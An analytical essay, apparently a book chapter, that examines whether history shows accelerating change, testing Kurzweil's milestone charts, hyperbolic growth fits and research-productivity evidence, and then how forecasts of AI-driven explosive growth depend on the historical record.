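Kurzweil's evidence for the rest of history is a chart of major events. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the years by ten. On his list, two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

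A list can produce this line even if nothing accelerated. People remember recent events better than distant ones and divide them more finely. Suppose a compiler picks one event from about 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The table shows the gaps between these events and how many notable events would have happened in each gap under two assumptions.

| Listed event (years ago) | Years to next listed event | Real events in the gap, one a year throughout | Real events in the gap, if their pace was slowing |
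|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each gap is nine-tenths of the time before the present, so the points lie on a perfectly straight line. The compiler would draw the same line whether the pace of change had stayed steady or fallen by three-quarters. The gaps would also shrink to nothing at the present no matter when the compiler lived.

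The writer Kevin Kelly made this last point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his site The Technium, arguing that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which outsiders can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity. This clears up a misunderstanding of the word "singularity", but a compiler's memory can bias the chart under either meaning.

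Old lists could help settle whether the acceleration is real or only an effect of memory. If it is real, the gaps between the dates on an old list should shrink towards zero at a time well after the list was made. If the gaps in François Meyer's 1947 list kept shrinking at the same rate, they would reach zero in about 2190. This is some evidence that memory alone doesn't explain the pattern, but it comes from only one list of four dates.

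### What the lists contain

Kurzweil defended the line by arguing that it does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. He took most of the lists from the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) had collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet.

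The fifteen lists are much less independent than they seem. Two are by Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admitted that he had supplied the dates for one list, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that the other lists had heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment. Except for Sagan, the other compilers neglected the twentieth century, and Modis made his own list partly to fill that gap. The most recent milestones, where the acceleration is supposed to be most dramatic, therefore depend largely on Modis's judgement.

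Sagan's list has a different problem because it compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which each second represents nearly 500 years. For the last 4,800 years, Sagan named roughly one set of events per second, so the sets are 400 to 500 years apart and show no acceleration. Modis recognised that the calendar format had caused this. The spacing of events in the lists that do show acceleration may also reflect how those lists were made.

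Modis's grouping could also have helped create the pattern. He sorted the 302 dates into intervals that get longer further back in time, and chose them so that each contained one cluster. Intervals like these tend to produce milestones that are further apart in the distant past.

Adding more lists can correct for one compiler's odd choices, but not for a bias that all compilers share. Modis came to suspect such a bias. After someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He thought fading memory could by itself explain the whole pattern.

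### Modis's S-curve

Modis had used the same milestones to argue that change was about to slow down. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by another after 50 years brings twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years. Since Modis did not measure change in any other way, his results depend completely on the dates.

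Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the amount of change at each milestone. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, but the data did not rule out either. On the S-curve, the fastest change in history came around 1990. Because the curve is symmetrical, he also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life.

The two curves gave very different forecasts. About twenty years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve predicts the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

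This counts against the exponential only if one accepts Modis's view of what has happened since 1995, the date of his last milestone. Someone else could count the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks as a milestone, or the arrival in 2022 of chatbots that could converse on almost any subject. The test would have been much stronger if Modis had said in 2002 how he would recognise a milestone.

Modis also predicted the limits of particular technologies, which are easier to check. He argued that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would level off at 33% in the rest of the world. He expected about a decade of slow growth before another wave. Instead, use kept climbing, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 68% of the world's people were online in 2024. Even if that included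 everyone in the United States and the European Union, more than 60% of people in the rest of the world were online, nearly twice his ceiling.

His forecast for computer chips failed too. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's 2012 Poulson processor had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 processor with built-in graphics, has 92 billion, about 30 times as many.

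According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends eventually become S-curves, but thinks this will happen only after the Singularity. Modis objects that a chain of S-curves also has a ceiling, because the whole chain follows a larger S-curve. He may eventually be right, but his failed forecasts about the internet and computer chips are examples of the usual mistake with S-curves, which is to expect the ceiling too soon.

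### Korotayev's hyperbola

Kurzweil calls the acceleration on his milestone chart exponential, but a straight line on that chart does not represent exponential growth. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, and a paradigm shift now takes ten years, one a thousand years ago would have taken about 10^31 years, far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil avoids this result by saying that the doubling time used to be longer. The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev derived the curve this implies in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018).

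Korotayev divided 1 by each gap to get the number of milestones per year. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, the best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. This rate is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in 2029. It doubles whenever the time left halves, which took about 500 years from 1000 CE but only about 12 from 2005. Kurzweil's doubling time of a decade was therefore roughly right for the early twenty-first century, but not for earlier times.

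Korotayev then repeated the calculation with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked in Moscow without knowing about Modis and had used none of the same sources. Panov's list has fewer events, and many of them are different. The best fit was almost the same, with a constant of 1.886 instead of 2.054 and a singularity date of 2027. Korotayev took this match, and the similarity to von Foerster's population formula, as evidence of a simple law behind billions of years of evolution.

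However, recency bias would produce the same result. In the made-up list above, the gap is always nine-tenths of the time before the present, so the number of listed events per year is 1.11 divided by that time. This fits a hyperbola perfectly, with the singularity in the compiler's present, even though the real pace was steady. Modis and Panov made their lists within about two years of each other, and both fitted dates are less than 30 years later. On a chart covering billions of years, that difference depends on the last few points. Because the lists used separate sources, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but two people living at the same time can share the same recency bias.

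Korotayev expects development to slow down after the date at which his formula's rate of change becomes infinite. The formula predicts about five new milestones between 2000 and late 2026, and a rate of about one a year now, where each milestone is comparable to the industrial revolution or the invention of writing. Milestones have not come that fast, so either the slowdown has already begun or the formula was never a law, and the lists of milestones are not enough to tell which.

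Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, derived the same hyperbola from the idea that new things come from combining existing ones. In their equation, the rate of new milestones grows exponentially with the number so far. They knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assumed that any combination might matter. It is hard to see how some milestones, such as the first flowering plants and the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, could have combined to help produce later ones, such as the steam engine.

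Their warning about dates is more useful. The infinity disappears if the process moves forward in separate steps, as in Roodman's point about delays in adopting inventions. The continuous and stepwise versions also diverge as the singularity approaches, so Bellina and colleagues advise against using the fitted values for long-range predictions. They add that the hyperbola describes the rate at which new milestones occur, but the total size of the population. This difference weakens Korotayev's comparison with von Foerster.

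The economic historian Graeme Snooks objected more generally that this kind of forecasting is unscientific historicism, meaning that it treats the past course of history as a law that fixes the future. This criticism applies more to the milestone chart than to the computing trend. Chip designers use computers to design better chips, so the computing trend has a known process behind it, which could continue or stop. But nobody has identified a process that sets the time between milestones in both the evolution of mammals and the history of printing.

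### The forecasts so far

The table compares some of Kurzweil's dated forecasts with events up to late 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest supercomputer matches his estimate of the brain's capacity | 2010 | Happened in 2013 |
| Computers read documents and make use of what they have read | 2010s | Roughly right; language models could do this by about 2020 |
| A drug lets people eat as much as they want without gaining weight | 2008–2013 | No such drug; those that spread after 2021 work mainly by reducing appetite |
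| $1,000 buys the brain's capacity | About 2023 | Short by a factor of 50 to 400 |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | Not close |
| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Open |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Even Kurzweil's successes can be hard to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines his early prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. He was right, and the number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000. But much of what he described already existed. The French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and people used them to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and send messages.

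Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is more impressive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him predicting that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". With three years left, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still unreliable at much ordinary professional work, and robots remain far behind people at most physical jobs. If "everything" means most work done on a computer, he could well be right to within a few years. The literal forecast is much less likely to come true on time.

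However, AI has not followed the route Kurzweil thought most promising. He expected researchers to learn the brain's design by scanning it, eventually with billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he thought would be feasible by 2030. He also mentioned training large neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened. His prediction for 2045, which requires people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold, is too far away to check, and better chatbots are only weak evidence for it.

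### Computing and the rest of history

Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil began with trends in computer hardware and extended them to the whole history of the universe. His AI forecasts do not depend on that extension or on the milestone chart. He dated human-level hardware by estimating the brain's capacity and projecting the price of computing, and he set the date of the Singularity in his book's chapter on computing capacity.

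Success in AI is therefore good evidence for the narrower trend. It shows that computing could keep getting cheaper for decades through several changes of technology, and that this would matter enormously for AI. Most people underestimated both. But it provides very little evidence about whether evolution and human history share a law of acceleration. If chips had stopped improving in 2005, AI would probably be far less capable today, but the chart from the origin of life to the World Wide Web would look the same.

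Kurzweil's forecasts outside computing are a better test of the broad law, since he wrote that it applies to "all of technology". At a 2003 conference, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that the weight-loss drug would arrive within fifty years, and Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten. The drug and the nanotechnology factories both depended on progress in biology and materials speeding up as it had in computing, but so far that progress has been much slower than he expected.

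## Steady growth in rich countries since the nineteenth century

By Roodman's figures, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. At that rate it doubles every 41 years, and by 2019 it had multiplied by about 29. Growth did not speed up as computers improved enormously during the twentieth century, even though the United States led much of that work. Records for these two centuries are far better than for any earlier period, so they are the best test of theories in which growth keeps speeding up.

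The test works best in the most productive countries. A poorer country can grow very fast for a few decades by adopting machines and methods from abroad, as Japan did after 1945. The most productive countries cannot grow this way, so growth in their output per person, called frontier growth, depends on new ideas. The United States has been near the frontier for most of the period.

If US output per person had grown by 1.7% in 1820, and its growth rate had then risen with its size as strongly as Roodman estimates for world output (B = 0.55), it would have become infinite in about 1927. Even with B at 0.1, its growth would have risen to 2.6% a year by 2019. Growth in total US output slowed because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Adding the long-run average growth in output per person, 1.7% a year, to each gives total growth of about 4.6% a year in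 the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s.

World output growth kept rising for longer, peaking at about 5% a year in the 1960s. Part of that growth came from Japan and western Europe catching up with the United States, which they could do only once. Roodman describes a reasonable forecast based on such details, in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. Even the high version of the UN's 2019 projections had population growth slowing to 0.7% by 2100, and adding frontier growth of 1.7% gives a total of about 2.4%.

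### When higher incomes stopped meaning more children

In Kremer's model, people have more children when they have more food, but Americans had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Women had nearly seven on average in the 1820s, fewer than four by 1900 and about 1.6 now. The world average fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today.

In *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog post that he labelled very speculative, Scott Alexander used data in which the world economy's doubling time shrank for thousands of years and stopped shrinking in about 1960. He attributed this to population leaving its hyperbolic path. After that, he argued, extra output went into machines and higher incomes instead of more inventors, and "tractors can't invent things". He concluded that the old trend no longer gave any reason to expect an economic singularity, unless AI systems could take the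 place of the missing researchers.

He also suggested that industrialisation did not break the earlier trend in total output. On this view, births could not keep up with technology, so income per person rose instead, as in Kremer's fuller model. That could explain why living standards rose when they did, but Roodman found in his tests that total output in the nineteenth century was also well above the earlier trend.

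The year 1960 is too early for Alexander's explanation. World population growth peaked later in the 1960s or close to then, depending on the estimates, and population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve until the early 1990s. Children born in 1965 would have invented little before the late 1980s, so falling birth rates cannot explain why world output growth slowed in the 1970s. The end of rapid catch-up growth is a better explanation. In the leading economies, the link between income and family size had broken much earlier, and Alexander himself says Britain had left the hyperbolic path by about 1900.

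A larger problem is that growth in Kremer's simple model depends on population size, whether or not population is still accelerating. World population has grown about eightfold since 1820. If technology had followed the simple model, frontier growth would also have risen about eightfold, from 1.7% to nearly 14% a year. Smaller families explain why population stopped accelerating, but not why so many more people didn't produce faster growth. Alexander mentioned one possible reason, that inventors make the easy discoveries first.

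### Jones's theory of steady growth

Charles Jones made that reason central to his theory. In 1995 he pointed out that the number of researchers had risen enormously while US growth had stayed roughly constant. This contradicted the leading models of the time, in which more researchers should have meant faster growth. His alternative is the equation that Kremer borrowed from him. In a simple version, with β in place of 1 − φ and ψ equal to 1,

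g = a·S·A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, S is the number of researchers and a is a constant. β measures how quickly further percentage improvements get harder. If it is positive, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises by β·g a year. If that number grows at the rate n, technology growth settles at

g = n/β

Jones and three other economists later estimated β at about 3 for the US economy, which means that each doubling of technology cuts research productivity by a factor of about 8. The table uses that value. Technology starts out growing by 1.33% a year, the steady rate when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, and then the growth rate of researchers changes.

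| Yearly growth in researchers | Technology growth after 25 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.35% | 2.62% | 2.67% |
| 4% | 1.33% | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| 2% | 0.96% | 0.82% | 0.67% |
| 0% | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0% |

If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology growth would halve in 25 years and halve again over the next 50. Doubling how fast the number of researchers grows would eventually double technology growth. Technology growth would rise without limit only if the number of researchers grew ever faster, as it could when more output led to more people.

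In 2003 Jones proposed population growth as the most plausible ultimate source of steady economic growth. But the US population growth rate has fallen by three-quarters since the 1820s, and growth in output per person did not slow with it. This is one reason Roodman thinks steady growth has no natural theory. Jones argues that other sources of researchers made up for the decline in population growth. In 2002 he estimated that rising education and a rising share of workers in research accounted for 80% of recent US growth, and world population growth for less than 20%.

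Neither source of growth can last forever, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100% and people can spend only so many years in school. Jones's theory therefore predicts an eventual slowdown unless population growth speeds up or something else replaces human researchers. The theory explains well why growth did not accelerate, but it is less convincing about why growth was so steady, since the rise in research and education had to offset the slowdown in population growth by about the right amount.

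### How much harder research has become

The estimate of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) directly measured the decline in research productivity. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the whole US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. They estimated the number of researchers as the number that spending on research and other intellectual property could have hired at the average earnings of highly educated men.

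Bloom and colleagues reported in a September 2017 working paper that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Effort rose by only 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, and growth in total factor productivity fell by a little less than half.

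The economy-wide figures might have been misleading if researchers had spread out over more and more products, since each product could then have kept improving at a constant rate with a constant number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined particular technologies and firms.

| Field | Measure of progress | Decline in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips since the early 1970s | Transistors per chip | 6.8% a year, or 18-fold in total |
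| Maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield | About 5% a year |
| New drugs | Approvals by the US regulator | 3.5% a year |
| US firms | Growth in sales and similar measures | About 10% a year |

Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms. Results in medicine varied more. According to an MIT Sloan summary of the research, productivity in cancer research has fallen since the 1970s by a factor of 1.2 when the researchers counted all publications, and by 4.8 when they counted clinical trials. It rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a new field may get easier before they get harder.

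These results depend on what counts as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that chip makers were adding over a million times as many transistors per chip each year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, and fell 18-fold only if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine, so their figures for the three fields are not strictly comparable. In *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth similarly asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

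Percentage growth is the right benchmark for the history of acceleration, because acceleration means a rising percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Their evidence shows that it is getting harder in most of the fields they examined, but not that scientists are having fewer good ideas.

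The economy-wide estimate has its own weaknesses. TFP can rise when workers move to better-run firms, even if nobody invents anything. The spending measure includes films, books and music, which aren't meant to raise productivity, and leaves out foreign research that Americans use. Bloom and colleagues doubted that reasonable corrections would change the basic result. They are probably right that research productivity fell, since corrections would have to offset a 23-fold rise in effort, but the 13-year figure is much less certain.

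Later research has supported the finding of a decline in research productivity but complicated the explanation. In 2020 Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found falling research productivity among firms in Germany and China. In 2025 Teresa Fort and four colleagues linked US firms to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If patents are a reasonable measure of ideas, part of the apparent fall in research productivity has causes outside research, such as weaker competition or slower growth in demand.

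### Gordon's one-time inventions

The economist Robert Gordon put less weight on the number of researchers than on what there was to invent. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that a cluster of inventions between about 1870 and 1970 changed life in ways that nobody can repeat. They included electric power, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone. A household can stop carrying water by hand only once, for example. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly become faster since.

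Gordon's figures for yearly US growth show a bulge in the middle of the twentieth century, which the long-run average of 1.7% hides.

| Period | Output per person | Output per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Gordon regarded the faster growth of 1996 to 2004, when businesses adopted the internet, as a temporary revival. He forecast that output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040 and output per person by 0.8%.

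The history supports his claim that inventions differ greatly in importance, and that a country can have an exceptional half-century without starting a lasting acceleration. But his forecast also assumes that no comparable inventions are coming, which a list of past inventions cannot establish. Someone writing in 1870 could have argued just as reasonably that nothing as important would follow the steam engine and the railway.

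*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, interprets the slowdown as part of a cycle. In this account, growth rises as businesses adopt a major new technology and falls once they have exhausted its uses, so another such technology could raise it again. ITIF hopes AI will do so but expects its effects over the next decade to fall short of a revolution. Such waves also fit the bulge in Gordon's figures, and they imply that growth fluctuates around a fairly steady average rather than rising ever faster.

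### Growing research effort and uncounted goods

As in Kremer's and Roodman's models, falling research productivity would not have prevented acceleration if research effort had grown fast enough. Productivity might well have been falling during earlier periods of acceleration too, since the easiest improvements to a plough or a sailing ship also came first. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so sharply in computer chips because the rapid growth in effort used up the easier improvements sooner. If so, the 13-year halving time would have been longer had research grown more slowly.

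This reply explains how growth could accelerate again, but the steady growth of the last two centuries is still evidence against it. US research effort has grown by more than 4% a year since the 1930s, yet frontier growth has not risen. Anyone who forecasts acceleration has to explain why research effort would now grow much faster than that.

Another reply is that acceleration continued but the statistics missed it. Statisticians measure real growth by removing price changes, and they cannot compare a smartphone's price in 2010 with its price in 1990, when none were on sale. If they start tracking a new product only after it is on sale, they miss much of the benefit of its arrival. Free services such as online maps and email add little to measured output, however much people use them.

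Nineteenth-century statistics also undercount the benefits of new goods. In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light, rather than of candles, oil and electricity, and found that standard methods had missed an enormous fall in its cost since 1800. Correcting for new goods would therefore raise estimates of past growth as well as recent growth, and could make the slowdown after 1970 look worse. In 2017 Chad Syverson estimated that the US productivity slowdown after 2004 had reduced annual output by about $3 trillion by 2015, far more than estimates of the uncounted benefits of the internet.

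Roodman's model implied about twice the measured growth by 2019. Mismeasurement could explain this gap only if statisticians now miss about half of all growth and missed a much smaller share in the 1960s, when measured growth was well above the model's figure. Uncounted goods probably make official growth rates somewhat too low, but there is no good evidence that they conceal an acceleration of that size.

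### Productivity in late 2026

US productivity growth has recovered from its low point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the following growth rates for output per hour in nonfarm businesses.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
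| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

This recovery counts against Gordon's forecast so far, even allowing for productivity usually growing faster in these businesses than in the whole economy. But it has only brought growth back to its average since 1947.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures put productivity growth at 2.3% in 2025, down from 3.2% in 2024, so they do not show the liftoff described in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Ma reported in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase", in which companies see gains from a new technology after spending years reorganising around it, which lowers measured productivity at first.

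AI may not have caused the recovery either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small. They thought the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

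AI has affected the economy more through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of US output, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The boom had therefore raised output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Over the roughly two years since the boom began, the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

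These gains come from people and companies buying more, and Furman's simulation leaves out any increase in what workers can produce. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". An effect that small is hard to separate from ordinary error in the data. For example, in November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

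## How forecasts of AI-driven growth use the historical record

AI has had little effect on productivity figures so far, but many forecasters expect it to speed up growth after a long period of steady rates. They differ widely in how much they rely on the historical record. If the ancient population figures turned out to be worthless, some would have to rethink their forecasts, while others would need to change very little.

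The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes little use of the historical record in *Superintelligence* (2014). Early in the book, he describes Hanson's growth modes and notes that another jump like the last two would make the world economy double about every two weeks. But he adds that the case for expecting a revolution in machine intelligence doesn't need to rely on extrapolating economic growth.

Bostrom argues that a system improves at a rate equal to the effort people and machines put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its ability. If the difficulty stays constant, its ability then grows exponentially. This argument does not depend on the historical growth modes, which mainly give readers a reason to doubt that growth of a few percent a year is permanent.

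### The loop that AI might restore

Economic forecasts of an AI-driven speed-up usually rely on a new version of the feedback loop in Kremer's model. The original loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do research, companies could spend extra output on computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again.

Ord shows what this does to Jones's equation for research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and let C be the amount of computing. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to C·A, and efficiency grows at the rate

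g = a·C^ψ·A^(ψ−β)

β measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and ψ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With a fixed amount of computing, the feedback loop speeds up growth only if ψ is larger than β. For example, if ψ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. If β is instead 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole US economy, each doubling cuts the growth rate by three-quarters, and only a rapid increase in computing could keep growth up.

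### Davidson's report on explosive growth

Davidson used the long-run record more than most forecasters. In Roodman's data, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred, so extending the pattern gives 30% annual growth within a few decades. Because Davidson attributed this acceleration to the feedback loop between ideas and people, he would expect growth to speed up again by default if AI restored the loop.

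This argument would be much weaker if the early figures were wrong. Growth would still have risen around the industrial revolution, but there would be less reason to think that the loop caused it.

Davidson's other main argument uses the standard models of recent growth, so it doesn't need ancient data. In these models, each added machine raises output by less than the last because there are only so many workers to run the machines. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, this limit would disappear, and extra output could pay for more machines, which would produce more output.

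Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on his analysis. Suppose that, with technology unchanged, doubling all machines and AI systems multiplies output by 2^α, where α is below 1 because land and other inputs are limited. Doubling the number of AI researchers also improves technology. On the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, it eventually does so by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. The two effects together multiply output by

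2^(α+0.32)

Doubling the inputs therefore more than doubles output if α is above 0.68, and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting much harder to find. At an α of 0.9, output would be multiplied by 2.3. The calculation uses no history except the US research record since the 1930s. Its weak point is the assumption that AI can replace people in nearly every kind of work.

Davidson also looked at a survey that asked experts to forecast growth up to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year, and their mean estimate for the world was 2.1%. He pointed out that the organisers had shown them growth rates only from 1900 to 2000 and had not mentioned AI. The participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Their answers are a reasonable summary of what to expect based on the last century, but they are little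 evidence about whether AI could change the pattern.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was also quite likely, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

### Karnofsky's atoms argument

The main argument of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* projects growth forward without using ancient figures. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's, so Karnofsky expects growth to slow or stop long before then.

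In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers the objection that people can come to value things more without using more matter. He makes the deliberately extravagant assumptions that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each enjoy a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would pass even that total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those people's lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. He accepts that this isn't a proof, but it makes ten thousand more years of 2% growth very hard to believe.

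The next table shows how long other growth rates could last before output had grown 10^70-fold.

| Growth of world output | Years until it has grown 10^70-fold |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,100 |
| 3% a year | 5,500 |
| 30% a year | 610 |
| 100% a year | 230 |
| Doubling every month | 19 |

This limit is too distant to help much with forecasts for the present century, since even explosive growth could last six hundred years before reaching it. The atoms argument shows that present growth is temporary, but not whether it will speed up before it ends. Karnofsky lists three possible outcomes: stagnation, explosion and collapse.

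He relies more on history when he argues that an explosion is likely enough to take seriously. He cites Roodman's curve and Isaac Asimov's chronology of science, which starts in 4 million BCE but has 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500. He concedes that such books may be biased towards the recent past, the same problem that affects Kurzweil's lists of milestones.

In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considered what would change if better data showed no long acceleration in growth. He would replace Roodman's projection with one based on growth modes, which would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. The theoretical argument about AI would stand, though with less historical support. He could still answer the objection that AI-driven growth would break a pattern of constant growth, since growth has changed speed before.

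This fairly describes how little his case depends on a smooth curve. But he compared continuous acceleration only with a series of growth modes. If industrialisation was a one-off escape from the limits of farming, there is no series to extend, and the forecast has to rest almost entirely on the theory.

### Counting AI researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The decade would start once AI systems together contributed as much to research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within twenty years and possible much sooner. They don't fit a curve to long-run history to make this forecast.

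Their argument compares how fast human and AI research effort are growing.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest AI models | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold |
| Computing available to run AI models | 2.5-fold |
| Human research effort | 4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives progress of more than 10-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this progress makes AI of a given quality about 10 times cheaper to run each year, which roughly matches past falls in price. If computing also grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times as large as an increase of 4%.

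They then work out how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would need. Following Bloom and colleagues, they set ψ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25%

To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort would first have to rise 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to offset ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. In a scenario described as conservative, AI research effort grows 5-fold a year after matching human effort. Over ten years, it rises about ten million-fold and produces more than 300 years of progress.

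The calculation uses historical data on US research since 1930, which supplies β, and trends in AI over about 15 years. It doesn't use population figures for ancient times. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also doesn't depend on AI improving itself. They give roughly even odds that AI research on AI software would speed up its own progress. They compare the case where it doesn't to the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have saved its own designers some time but did not set off an explosion in photocopier research.

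The calculation treats thinking as the only input to research, but many fields also depend on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if experiments and equipment did not increase, AI research effort would have to grow 43% faster to keep the same pace. They reply that AI could design better experiments and replace some with simulations. Fast progress in mathematics and computer science could also make up for slow progress in medicine.

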